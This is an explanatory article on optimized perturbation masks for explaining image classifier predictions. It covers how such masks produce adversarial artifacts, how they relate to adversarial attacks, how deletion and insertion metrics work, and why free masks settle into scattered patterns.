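# Adversarial artifacts in optimized perturbation masks

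## Explaining a prediction by optimizing a mask

A perturbation mask is a tool for explaining an image classifier's output for a single image. Suppose a neural network labels a photograph "flute". One way to find what in the photograph led to that label is to search for a small region whose removal makes the "flute" score drop sharply, or for a small region that keeps the score high on its own. The mask records that region as an array of values from 0 to 1, one per pixel, giving the share of the original image to keep at each pixel. Gradient descent searches for the mask by improving a candidate in many small steps.

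A known weakness of such searches is that a mask can change the score through structure that the mask itself creates, without removing or keeping any evidence in the photograph. This kind of pattern is called an adversarial artifact, after adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, usually by optimization, so that a model misclassifies them. Anyone who reads an artifact as an explanation will form a false belief about the model.

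### What a classifier computes

An image classifier takes a grid of pixels and returns one number per class. Much of the research on masks uses ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks that accept images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. The last layer of the network produces a raw score for every class, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits $q_1, q_2, \dots$ into probabilities, as *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) sets out:

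$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}$$

With logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "car", the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.006. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the probability of one class also depends on the logits of the others. If the logit for "dog" rises from 3 to 8, the probability of "cat" falls to about 0.05, even though the logit for "cat" has not changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) generates images that maximise the logit of a class rather than its probability, because an optimizer can also raise the probability by lowering the logits of other classes. Below, $f_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ on image $x$, whether logit or probability.

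### Gradients and grey squares

A saliency map assigns each pixel a number for how much it matters to the score. The simplest version, still the textbook one in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), is the gradient of the class score with respect to the input, which measures how fast the score changes as each pixel's value changes. Simonyan and colleagues motivated it with a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of pixel values and a large weight means an important pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the gradient supplies the weights. One pass of backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes gradients during training, computes them. The map then shows which pixels need to change least to affect the score most.

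The gradient does not quite tell people what they want to know about a prediction. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, pointed out that a linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, so every photograph would get an identical map. The gradient also describes only the effect of tiny changes, and removing a dog from a picture is a large change.

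Occlusion makes a large change to an image and measures the result. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across test images and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. On a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball". But each measurement hides only one patch. In the terms of *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), occlusion gives the marginal contribution of a patch to the complete image and ignores every other combination of patches. If a photograph contains two dogs, hiding either one may barely change the score because the other is still visible, and the map would then show both dogs as unimportant. Trying all combinations is infeasible because even a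 coarse grid of 14 by 14 patches has $2^{196}$ of them.

### The masked image

Fong and Vedaldi got around this by making the hiding continuous, so that calculus could choose the combination. Let $x$ be the original image, $r$ a reference image that replaces whatever the mask removes, and $m$ the mask. The masked image is

$$m \cdot x + (1-m)\cdot r$$

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Where $m$ is 1 the original pixel survives, where it is 0 the reference pixel takes over, and a value of 0.5 gives an equal mix.

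There are three common references. A constant reference is a single colour everywhere, often grey or an average colour. A noise reference draws a random value for each pixel. A blur reference is a heavily blurred copy of the image itself, which keeps broad patches of colour and loses the detail. (Fong and Vedaldi's own version of blur varies the strength of the blurring from pixel to pixel. Qi, Khorram and Li (2020), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, mix the image with one fixed blurred copy, which fits the formula exactly.)

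None of these replacements is neutral. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give the example of painting a region green, which may supply evidence for grass and therefore for animals that often stand on it, such as giraffes. They call this introduced evidence. Blur can leave existing evidence in place, since much of a blurred seashore or mountain range is still recognisable. The choice of replacement can change the results considerably. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which searches for the smallest set of pixels sufficient for a class, the masked images had a mean class probability of 0.682 with a grey reference and 0.934 with a blurred one, averaged over ten images. Some of that gap may come from evidence that survives the blur and some from the grey itself lowering the probability, but the averages alone cannot show how much comes from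 each.

### Two objectives and one search

The deletion objective is to find the smallest change to the image that lowers the class score:

$$\min_{m}\ \lambda\,\lVert 1-m\rVert_1 + f_c\big(m\cdot x+(1-m)\cdot r\big)$$

The term $\lVert 1-m\rVert_1$ sums $1-m$ over all pixels, so it measures how much of the image the mask replaces, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per fully replaced pixel. At $\lambda = 0.0001$, replacing 1,000 pixels completely adds a penalty of 0.1, so it lowers the objective if the class probability falls by more than 0.1.

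The preservation objective turns this around and looks for the smallest part of the image that keeps the score high:

$$\min_{m}\ \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1 - f_c\big(m\cdot x+(1-m)\cdot r\big)$$

A mask can also be optimized to preserve the prediction, with a penalty on how much of the image it keeps. This search can return a quite different region from a search for what to delete, even for the same prediction. Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph of seals for which the smallest sufficient region contains parts of one seal's face, including the whiskers, and the classifier is still more than 90% confident in "seal". The smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction is much larger, because it has to take out all the evidence for seals. Both are legitimate descriptions of the model, but one shows what is sufficient for the prediction and the other shows what is necessary for it, so a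 reader needs to know which objective produced a mask.

One run of the deletion search goes like this:

1. Choose a starting mask. Qi and colleagues begin with all ones, which leaves the image untouched. Fong and Vedaldi begin with the smallest centred circle that already suppresses the score by 99%.
2. Build the masked image, run the classifier on it, and add the size penalty to the class score.
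3. Backpropagate from that total through the classifier to the mask. The network's own weights stay fixed.
4. Move every mask value a small step in the direction that lowers the total.
5. Clip any value that has left the range from 0 to 1, and go back to step 2.

The chain rule shows what drives step 4. Write $\tilde{x}$ for the masked image. The effect of the mask value at pixel $i$ on the score is

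$$g_i = \sum_{\text{colours}} (x_i - r_i)\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial \tilde{x}_i}$$

and the gradient of the whole objective at that pixel is $g_i - \lambda$. The mask value therefore goes down where $g_i$ exceeds the price $\lambda$, and up elsewhere. With toy numbers, take $\lambda = 0.01$, a step size of 10 and a pixel with mask value 0.9. If $g_i$ is 0.03, the new value is $0.9 - 10 \times 0.02 = 0.7$, and the pixel fades towards the reference. If $g_i$ is only 0.002, the value rises to 0.98. A pixel that started at 0.95 with the same small $g_i$ would land on 1.03, and clipping puts it back to 1.

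Because of the factor $x_i - r_i$, $g_i$ is zero wherever the image and the reference have the same colour, and the mask value there has no effect on the score. For example, a search with a black reference cannot mark the fur of a jet-black cat, however much the classifier relies on it.

Fong and Vedaldi ran 300 rounds of this loop with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, at a step size of 0.1. They minimised the softmax probability from GoogLeNet, a convolutional network (one that slides small learned filters over the image). Classes compete here too, so the probability of "flute" can fall because the flute has gone or because something else in the masked image now scores higher. Qi and colleagues later timed the method at about 17 seconds per full-resolution mask on one graphics card, with a cap of 500 rounds.

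Optimizing a mask is slower than computing a single gradient, but it tests regions jointly. In a photograph with two dogs, the first gradient may be weak on both. Each round computes a new gradient on the current masked image, so as one dog fades, the score depends more on the other, and the mask can end up covering both. Fong and Vedaldi describe this as accumulating information over many gradient evaluations.

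Anyone can also check the result by running the masked image through the model. For the flute photograph, Fong and Vedaldi report a probability of 0.9973 before masking and 0.0007 after. They also used reruns to compare rival explanations. On a picture of a pickup truck, a different saliency method had highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring a box around the bumper raised the "pickup" probability from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box based on the learned mask lowered it to 0.018. On a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask unexpectedly picked out the spoon. Blurring the spoon lowered the probability from 0.610 to 0.015, while blurring the jar of sauce lowered it only to 0.351, probably because ImageNet's chocolate sauce photographs contain more spoons than jars. The plain boxes make these demonstrations more convincing because a box has no fine structure of its own. A rerun with the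 learned mask itself confirms only that the score fell, not why.

### Deletion and insertion scores

To compare many maps, most researchers use two scores from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which builds its own saliency maps by averaging random masks. Both scores use a ranking of the pixels from most to least important. The deletion score is the area under the curve of class probability as pixels are replaced with the reference in that order. A good map should make the probability drop quickly, so a lower score is better. The insertion score starts from the reference image and reveals the original pixels in the same order, and a higher score is better. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) writes the area as the average probability over all the steps.

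In an invented example, a map ranks the four blocks of an image in the order A, B, C, D. The full image has a probability of 0.90.

| Blocks processed so far | Probability when removing them | Probability when revealing only them |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| A, B | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| A, B, C | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.14 | 0.76 |

The deletion score is 0.14 and the insertion score is 0.76. A map that ranked the blocks in reverse would do much worse on both with the same classifier, scoring 0.54 and 0.36.

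The choice of reference image also affects deletion and insertion scores. Petsiuk and colleagues deleted pixels by replacing them with a constant colour, since a good classifier fills in small blurred gaps from the surroundings. They used a blurred canvas for insertion because a classifier can mistake an oval patch on a plain background for a balloon. Qi and colleagues used one strongly blurred image for both tests and got somewhat different scores for the same RISE method, so figures from different papers are not directly comparable.

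Both scores are still widely used, including for vision transformers, newer networks that process an image as a set of patches. But *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) notes that they are biased toward maps that concentrate on the few pixels to which the model is most sensitive, which are not always the evidence a person would want pointed out.

The deletion score is also very close to what the deletion objective minimises, as Qi and colleagues observe, so a mask optimised for that objective has an advantage when it is evaluated with that score. A free mask, meaning one at full resolution with no smoothness penalty and at most a penalty on its size, has $224 \times 224 = 50{,}176$ values that gradient descent can set independently. Fong and Vedaldi reported in 2017 that searches of this kind can go wrong, driving the class score to zero while the object is still in the picture.

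## Adversarial artifacts and how they differ from adversarial examples

Fong and Vedaldi show two masks that defeat a classifier without deleting the object. GoogLeNet classified both original photographs correctly and with high confidence, but no longer recognised either after masking. On a picture of a cup, the optimized mask added highly structured swirls along the rim. On a picture of a pole against the sky, the mask left the pole alone and put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022) identify the pole as a maypole in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*. The search for each mask minimised the scores of the five top-ranked classes together instead of the score of a single class.

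The search that produced these pictures was partly restrained, because the settings Fong and Vedaldi list under them include a total variation (TV) penalty, which penalises differences between neighbouring mask values. Yet Fong and Vedaldi blame the plain deletion objective for the pictures, and the TV penalty is one of the three remedies they recommend. The other two are shifting the mask at random by a few pixels (jitter) and enlarging the mask from a coarse grid.

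| Setting | Cup | Pole | Default in the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference image | constant, noise and blur jointly | constant | blur |
| Weight of the size penalty | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Weight of the TV penalty | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Jitter | not stated | not stated | 0 to 3 pixels |
| Coarse grid | not stated | not stated | 28 by 28 |

The pole search certainly ran without blur, the only safeguard known to be missing from either search. The cup search used blur alongside two other references. Fong and Vedaldi do not say whether jitter and the coarse grid were off, but they probably were, because the two are introduced as part of the remedy for artifacts. Both searches used the TV penalty, at its default weight for the pole and a tenth of that for the cup, so neither picture shows what a search does without it.

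Two pictures also don't show how often this happens. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) later wrote that searching for perturbations with a large effect "usually" yields pathological ones that trigger adversarial effects in the network. They cite the 2017 paper for this, but it contains no count of such cases.

Dabkowski and Gal, who call these patterns adversarial artifacts, reported a more extreme case in the same year. A classifier labelled a photograph "tabby cat" with high confidence, but no longer recognised the cat after they applied a mask so faint that a person can hardly see the difference. The example follows their description of the simplest kind of masking, which uses a constant colour as the reference. They give no penalty weights for it, so it proves that such masks exist but doesn't show how easily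 a search finds them.

These examples all come from convolutional networks. The evidence on vision transformers is newer and more indirect. In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) compared explanation methods on 500 ImageNet photographs, using the vision transformer ViT-B/16 as one of two classifiers. They removed the top-ranked 5% of each image, then 10%, and so on up to 95%, and averaged the drop in class probability. The average drop was 0.641 for integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph and often picks out single pixels all over the picture. It was smaller, 0.596, for their own masks, which they optimize to form compact regions. When they kept only the top-ranked pixels instead, the compact masks preserved the class probability better. It fell by 0.139 with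 those masks and by 0.261 with integrated gradients.

So on a transformer too, removing scattered pixels can damage a prediction more than removing a region that supports the class better on its own. However, neither method uses a free mask, and a large drop doesn't require scattered pixels. Grad-CAM, which highlights objects coarsely, reached 0.640 in the same test.

### Introduced evidence

A low score after masking may come from what the mask removed or from the evidence it introduced. Dabkowski and Gal's green patch illustrates the second case, here with invented numbers. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a zebra on sand a logit of 6 for "zebra", 1 for "giraffe" and negligible values for other classes. The probability of "zebra" is about 0.99. Painting part of the sand green leaves the zebra untouched and its logit at 6, but the network responds to the green as it would to grass,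 and the logit for "giraffe" rises to 7. The probability of "zebra" falls to 0.27, and a deletion search would mark the painted sand as important for recognising zebras.

In a preservation search, the same patch distorts the result in the opposite way. If the target class is "giraffe" and the reference image is green, the background supplies some of the evidence for that class, so a mask that keeps less of the giraffe can still succeed.

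Dabkowski and Gal treat adversarial artifacts as the worst case of introduced evidence. A plain patch adds whatever its colour happens to suggest to the network. A mask with fine structure can add a pattern that the optimizer has fitted to that network and that photograph. In the zebra example the culprit is the choice of green, and a grey reference might remove the problem. With the tabby cat, the information that destroys the prediction is in the arrangement of the mask values. This is why the definition of an adversarial artifact refers to structure that the mask itself creates. (Some later work uses a narrower definition, which counts only the artificial edges that a mask adds.)

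Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues point out in their review that if the masked image no longer resembles the training data, one cannot know whether performance dropped because of the perturbation's location or its nature.

Recent work still treats this as an open problem. Brinner and Zarrieß average their objective over several reference images because even a uniformly coloured patch may be informative to a network. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) fills the hidden regions with realistic content from a generative model. The generative model may reconstruct the feature that the mask was hiding, so the method enlarges the masked regions to make this less likely. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) avoids replacement content by occluding parts of the model instead of parts of the image. In this literature, "artifact" often means any unnatural look that a replacement leaves behind, including that of a grey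 square that nobody optimized. An adversarial artifact is more specific because it requires a search that can shape the mask.

### Masks that only look like artifacts

A mask in a surprising place may mark real evidence rather than an artifact. The spoon in the "chocolate sauce" photograph was such evidence, as the test with a plain blurred box confirmed. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which systems for detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays relied on the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart instead of the lungs. Someone who dismissed every mark outside the lungs as an artifact would have missed this fault. Fong and Vedaldi do not report the matching test for the pole, which would be to cover the same patch of sky with a plain blurred box.

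Sometimes the search fails to find a good mask. Qi and colleagues ran the 2017 method on a photograph of a yawl, a kind of sailing boat, and it picked out a person. On a photograph of an impala, it picked out the grass. They attribute both results to poor local optima, meaning masks that no small change can improve even though better masks exist. Their own search, which follows gradients averaged along the path to the reference image, found better masks. On a 28 by 28 grid with identical penalties, it reduced the total objective to 0.2241, compared with 0.3349 for the older search.

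An artifact differs from a poor local optimum because it can be an excellent solution to the objective as written. A stronger optimizer fixes a poor local optimum but may make artifacts easier to find. The two are hard to tell apart by eye, and the grass in an image of an impala might even be real evidence for the class if most of ImageNet's impalas stand on grass.

The hardest case to classify is a photograph of a daddy longlegs, an animal with very long, thin legs. Qi and colleagues computed full-resolution masks for it with and without random noise added to the image during the search. The mask covered the full length of the legs only when noise was added. They suggest that, without noise, breaking each leg may already be enough to reduce the network's confidence. This conjecture fits their other measurement, in which revealing only the pixels marked by the noise-free mask did less to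 restore the prediction.

Cutting a leg removes real evidence, since the network presumably responds to long unbroken lines, but it also creates gaps and loose ends that were not in the photograph. Qi and colleagues call the noise-free mask "more adversarial", which seems fair as a matter of degree. The marks are on the right object, unlike the marks beside the pole. The only mistake would be to conclude that the network responds to just a few points on each leg.

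### The mask search as a restricted attack

According to Qi and colleagues, mask optimization is similar to the optimization behind adversarial examples except for the TV term. To see how far this is true, it helps to write both in the same form. Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021), in *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, define a typical attack as a search for an added signal that changes the predicted label while its size stays under a fixed limit $\eta$. An attack that only wants to get rid of the correct class $c$ could be written as

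$$\min_{\delta}\ f_c(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert\le\eta$$

The masked image $m\cdot x+(1-m)\cdot r$ is also the original image plus something:

$$x+(1-m)\cdot(r-x)$$

Applying a mask therefore also adds a signal to the input, $\delta=(1-m)\cdot(r-x)$. Mask optimization and adversarial example search differ in which signals they can produce and how they penalize those signals.

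| | Adversarial attack | Deletion mask search |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | change the predicted label, sometimes to a chosen one | lower the score of a class |
| Variable | one number per colour value (150,528 at 224 by 224) | one number per pixel (50,176) |
| Allowed changes | any small addition | only movement towards the reference |
| Size measure | usually a cap on the added signal | a price on the total amount of replacement |
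| Purpose | fool the model, usually without people noticing | show people where the evidence is |

An attack could raise or lower a pixel's red, green and blue values independently, but a mask can only move them together towards the reference. For a pixel with values of 200, 120 and 40, and a grey reference with 128 in all three, a mask value of 0.95 changes the pixel by −3.6, +0.4 and +4.4. Lower mask values give larger changes in the same proportions, and no mask value can make this pixel redder. Many small changes are still possible. Here, any mask value over about 0.91 keeps all three changes below 8 levels out of 255, a common limit for attacks. The tabby cat example shows that moving pixels towards a single constant colour can be enough to erase a confident prediction.

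The size measures also differ, and the mask search uses the looser one. A cap on the largest change keeps every pixel close to its original value. The penalty in the deletion objective depends only on the sum of $1-m$, so a faint perturbation with $m=0.97$ over the whole image incurs the same penalty as completely replacing a compact block of about 39 by 39 pixels, although only the block would be meaningful to a reader.

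Artifacts in preservation searches are more like fooling images. Brinner and Zarrieß cite 2015 experiments in which networks made highly confident predictions for images that look like random noise. A preservation mask could similarly produce a high class score by combining scraps of the image, but a high score on the preserved part doesn't prove that this happened. Fong and colleagues show a porcupine photograph in which keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than keeping all of it. They used the score before the softmax, so weaker competition from other classes cannot explain the rise. The blurred part may have contained evidence against "porcupine", or the masking may have added evidence for it, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

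*Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (Kuriabov, Miller and Li, 2026) distinguishes attacks from explanations by "intent and structure". Attacks typically use changes meant to be hard to detect, while explanations should make coherent changes that mean something to a person. The formulas above don't include intent, and gradient descent optimizes only the objective, so an explanation differs from an attack only to the extent that the objective includes requirements about structure.

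### Mask searches on attacked images

Because attacks and masks are closely related, a mask search might behave oddly on an image that has already been attacked. Fong and Vedaldi tested this in 2017. They generated adversarial images with a fast gradient-based attack at a strength of 8, then ran their mask search, with its usual safeguards, for the top predicted class on both clean and attacked images. The masks for attacked images looked visibly abnormal. They then trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to classify images as clean or attacked using only their masks, with 4,000 images for training and 1,000 for validation. It reached 93.6% accuracy, far higher than with heatmaps from the other methods they tried.

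They also applied the masks to the attacked images. Over 5,000 images, the label the network had given the clean image ranked first 40.64% of the time, and the true label ranked first 37.32%. The clean-image label was always in the top five.

These results are striking for a method that was not designed as a defence, but they come from one type of attack at one strength. The top-five figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the original label was still in the top five before masking. Blurring weakens fine patterns anywhere in an image, so some of the recovery may have little to do with where the mask placed the blur. Fong and Vedaldi report no comparison with blurring a random region of the same size. An attacker who knew about the detector could also try to produce attacks whose masks look normal. Akhtar and colleagues note that new attacks often defeat published defences.

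Qi and colleagues studied attacked images by revealing pixels instead of hiding them. They attacked photographs with MI-FGSM, which takes repeated gradient steps with momentum, and computed masks for VGG19, another convolutional network. On the clean photographs, revealing a small portion of the pixels was often enough for a confident, correct prediction. On the attacked ones, they had to reveal almost the entire image before the network predicted the false label.

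This finding fits the idea that an attack spreads its effect thinly over the whole picture, while evidence for a real object is concentrated in one place. It is based on a handful of printed examples, and Qi and colleagues say they are not offering a defence, since an attacker could target the salient regions.

The same late rise can occur on an ordinary photograph. Qi and colleagues show a failure of their own method in which the class probability stayed flat until almost all the pixels were restored, and they call that mask adversarial. In their experience, such failures usually happen when the network's confidence is below 0.01 or its prediction is wrong. A late rise is therefore a warning sign, but it does not show whether the image or the mask is at fault.

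### Explanations built from attacks

Several groups have deliberately used the overlap to turn attacks into explanations. Elliott, Law and Russell, in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2021), start from counterfactual explanations, which state the smallest change that would have led to a different outcome. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. They argue that, for a classifier, such an explanation is the same thing as an adversarial perturbation. However, ordinary attacks that stop a network from seeing a bird make changes all over the image instead of concentrating on the bird, as one would hope.

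Their remedy is to add one term to the attack. Let $M(x')$ be the score of the original class on the altered image $x'$ minus the score of its strongest rival, $T$ a negative target for that margin, and $C^{(l)}$ the response of layer $l$ of the network. They minimise

$$\big(M(x')-T\big)^2+\lambda'\sum_{l}\big\lVert C^{(l)}(x')-C^{(l)}(x)\big\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2$$

Without the middle term, this is an ordinary adversarial attack, which looks for a small change that pushes the class's score below a rival's. The middle term penalises inner-layer responses that move away from those for the original photograph. The reasoning is that a deep network multiplies signals layer after layer, so a carefully chosen tiny change can grow enormously on its way to the output. The penalty discourages changes that rely on this growth. The map shows how much each pixel changed, with optional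 blurring.

Elliott and colleagues ran the attack with and without the extra term, mostly on VGG19 with batch normalization. In the localisation test, they drew a box around the largest highlighted region and counted an error if that box did not match the object's true box well enough. A map passed the pointing test if its highest point landed on the object. The deletion and insertion scores here are for maps without blur.

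| Test | Without the inner-layer term | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation error (lower is better) | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Pointing accuracy (higher is better) | 81.2% | 85.1% |

The extra term helps on every test, most clearly on insertion. But the unconstrained attack also does better than expected. It beats the 69.6% accuracy of always pointing at the centre of the image, so even an ordinary attack, once blurred, contains a good deal of information about where the object is.

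Elliott and colleagues also included a baseline that ignores the classifier and maps how much blurring the photograph changes each pixel. With moderate blur on all the maps, this baseline scored 0.14 on deletion and 0.59 on insertion, which beats the unconstrained attack (0.15 and 0.54) and comes fairly close to the constrained one (0.11 and 0.62). Evidently, a map can do well on these metrics partly by finding the detailed parts of a picture.

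People still cannot tell the altered images from the originals, even with the inner-layer term, so invisibility alone does not separate an attack from an explanation. The tabby cat mask is a poor explanation because readers cannot learn anything about the cat from its pattern, and making the pattern stronger would not help.

Kuriabov and colleagues impose structure on the pixels directly. They observe that unconstrained pixel-by-pixel searches often produce scattered changes that look like noise. Their penalty weights each pair of altered pixels by $1-e^{-d^2/8}$, where $d$ is the distance between them. The weight is about 0.12 for two neighbouring pixels and practically 1 for two pixels ten apart, so a compact change receives a much smaller penalty than a scattered one. Another version penalizes changes near the edges of objects less, because people pay attention to edges. That version should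 give tidier pictures, but the position of the changes is then not evidence that the network relies on edges, since the penalty steers changes towards edges whatever the network does.

An attacked image can also supply the replacement content for other explanation methods. In *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors*, Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris (2025) take images that a detector has classified as deepfakes and search for altered versions that it classifies as real. They use these versions to form the perturbations in four existing methods, including RISE. This mostly improved the methods' performance, and the modified methods outlined the manipulated regions more accurately. The attack supplies only the replacement content, and the existing methods still determine which regions to perturb.

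Akhtar and colleagues, building on their earlier paper, use a completely different kind of constraint, requiring a single added pattern to push many images towards the same target class. A pattern that only has to work on one photograph can rely on that photograph's peculiarities, so they argue that it reveals little about the network in general. They also refine the pattern by repeatedly feeding it through the network's convolutional layers, amplifying the areas that cause strong activity and setting the rest to zero. Recognisable shapes emerge, such as nails for the class "nail". Part of their clarity presumably comes from this filtering, although the filter itself comes from the network. The result shows what the network associates with nails in general, so it cannot show which part of a particular photograph led to the label.

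## Why gradient descent on a free mask finds scattered patterns

Nothing in the deletion objective ties the mask to the object in the photograph. Scattered changes elsewhere can achieve a better total than deleting the object, and they are likely to do so when five conditions hold:

1. The objective rewards any fall in the class score, whatever the cause.
2. The search can set the mask value of each pixel separately.
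3. Mixing the photograph with the reference image can create contrast that was not there before.
4. The classifier responds strongly to many small changes that all push the score the same way.
5. The size penalty is no higher for scattered pixels than for a compact region.

Most of the explanation for a free mask's scattered patterns follows from the formula. It includes the class score but no term for why the score fell. Every pixel has its own mask value, and the penalty adds up $1-m$ over the pixels, so moving the same mask values to different positions does not change the penalty. The formula does not determine how much new contrast a given reference image allows, or how strongly a real network responds to that contrast.

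Fong and Vedaldi argue that odd responses are to be expected. Networks learn from natural images, and images with such artifacts almost never occur in normal use, so training does little to control the score on them. Fong and Vedaldi accept that an artifact reveals something true about the network, but object that it reveals little about how the network behaves under normal conditions, which is what they want to explain.

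### The linear case

For a linear classifier, it is possible to solve the deletion objective exactly. Let the score be $f(x)=b+\sum_i w_i x_i$, with one weight per pixel, and let $u_i=1-m_i$ be the share of pixel $i$ that the mask replaces. The score of the masked image is then

$$f(\tilde{x}) = f(x)-\sum_i u_i\,a_i,\qquad a_i = w_i(x_i-r_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the amount by which the score falls when the reference replaces pixel $i$ completely. (In a colour image, $a_i$ is the sum over the three colour values.) Adding the size penalty gives the whole objective:

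$$f(x)+\sum_i u_i\,(\lambda-a_i)$$

Each pixel has its own term in this sum, so the search can treat each one separately. The best choice is to replace a pixel completely if $a_i$ is larger than $\lambda$ and to leave it alone if $a_i$ is smaller. The pixel's position and the state of its neighbours don't affect this choice. With $\lambda=0.001$, the solution replaces a sky pixel whose $a_i$ is 0.003 and keeps an object pixel whose $a_i$ is 0.0005.

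Fong and Vedaldi worked out the slope for a black reference, where $a_i$ is $w_i x_i$. They saw this as an improvement on the plain gradient because it depends on the photograph. But it also contains any fine pattern in the weights. If neighbouring weights often have opposite signs, the solution is a scatter of dots, even with a perfect optimizer.

### An example with 50,176 pixels

In this invented example, fully replacing any one of a photograph's 50,176 pixels changes the logit of the target class by 0.002. The logit goes down for half of the pixels (the "helpful" half) and up for the rest, and the two kinds are finely mixed.

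One mask replaces 10% of every pixel that supports the class. That lowers the logit by $25{,}088 \times 0.1 \times 0.002$, or about 5.0, and its L1 penalty (the sum of $1-m$) is 2,509. Another mask fully replaces an object that covers 5,018 pixels, 60% of which support the class. Replacing those 3,011 or so pixels lowers the logit, but replacing the other 2,007 raises it, so the net drop is about 2.0, with a penalty of 5,018. The scattered mask therefore lowers the logit two and a half times as much for half the penalty.

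Suppose there is only one rival class, its logit stays fixed, and the target class's logit starts 2 higher. Let $\lambda$ be 0.0001, Fong and Vedaldi's default.

| Mask | Fall in logit | L1 cost | Class probability | Probability plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Object fully replaced | 2.0 | 5,018 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Helpful half replaced by 10% | 5.0 | 2,509 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

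Lower totals are better, so with these numbers deleting the object is worse than doing nothing.

The linear solution above replaces each pixel completely or not at all, so it explains scatter but not faintness. Faint masks can arise because the search minimises a probability. The slope of the probability $p$ with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)$, which shrinks as $p$ approaches zero. Starting from an untouched photograph and taking small steps, gradient descent fades all the helpful pixels together, because they all have the same slope. It stops when $0.002\,p(1-p)$ has fallen to 0.0001, at which point $p$ is about 0.053 and the mask has replaced 9.7% of each helpful pixel. Completely replacing about 2,444 of the helpful pixels would give the same total, so the faintness comes from the path gradient descent takes. If some pixels have larger effects than others, the best mask concentrates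 on them and looks more like a scatter of strong dots.

Which pixels the mask changes matters far more than how much it changes them. If the mask replaced 10% of a random half of the pixels, the positive and negative effects would mostly cancel, and the logit would typically move by about 0.02 instead of 5.0. Gradient descent can select the right pixels because a single backward pass gives the sign of every pixel's effect. However, it needs to treat neighbouring pixels differently. A coarse grid prevents this, and random shifts between mask and image make it unreliable.

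Practical experience also suggests that the number of free values matters. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a review by the group behind Qi and colleagues' method, reports that adversarial masks are an especially severe problem at high resolution. Brinner and Zarrieß used nearly the same objective to explain decisions about texts and images, but for images they had to add a further penalty on differences between neighbouring mask values, because images have more variables and so give the optimizer more freedom.

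### Moving only towards the reference

A mask can only move a pixel towards the reference colour, so it is much weaker than an adversarial attack, but this restriction matters less than it seems. In the example, it rules out using the half of the pixels for which that move is unhelpful, and the scattered mask still easily outperforms the alternative.

Colour images add a second restriction, since the mask has to move red, green and blue together. Suppose that each of a pixel's three colour values has an effect of 1 unit, with a random sign. An attack can choose the direction for each value and gain 3 units per pixel. A mask gets the sum of the three effects, which is 3, 1, −1 or −3, and it can leave the pixels with negative sums alone. It therefore gains 0.75 units per pixel on average, a quarter of the attack's gain. This reduction gives little protection when tens of thousands of small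 effects add up.

The choice of reference image matters more. Suppose a patch of clear sky has a brightness of 200 and the grey reference has a brightness of 128. If the mask alternates between 1 and 0.9 from pixel to pixel, the sky alternates between 200 and 192.8. The photograph now contains a fine checkerboard where it had no detail. A noise reference allows more patterns, because it can make some pixels brighter and others darker.

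A blurred reference makes this impossible in the middle of a clear sky. Each pixel of the blurred copy is a weighted average of its surroundings, and if the surroundings are all 200, so is the average. The mask then mixes 200 with 200, and no pattern appears whatever its values are. Rearranging the formula for the masked image shows the general rule:

$$\tilde{x} = r + m\cdot(x-r)$$

When $r$ is a blurred copy of $x$, $x-r$ is the fine detail that the blur removed. The mask can keep or fade this detail, but it cannot strengthen it, reverse it, or add detail where there is none. Consistent with this, Fong and Vedaldi found that constant and noise references create artifacts more easily than blur does, by introducing sharp colour contrasts. Dabkowski and Gal similarly argue that it is much harder for a mask to produce fine patterns that carry a lot of evidence if it can only blur parts of the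 photograph.

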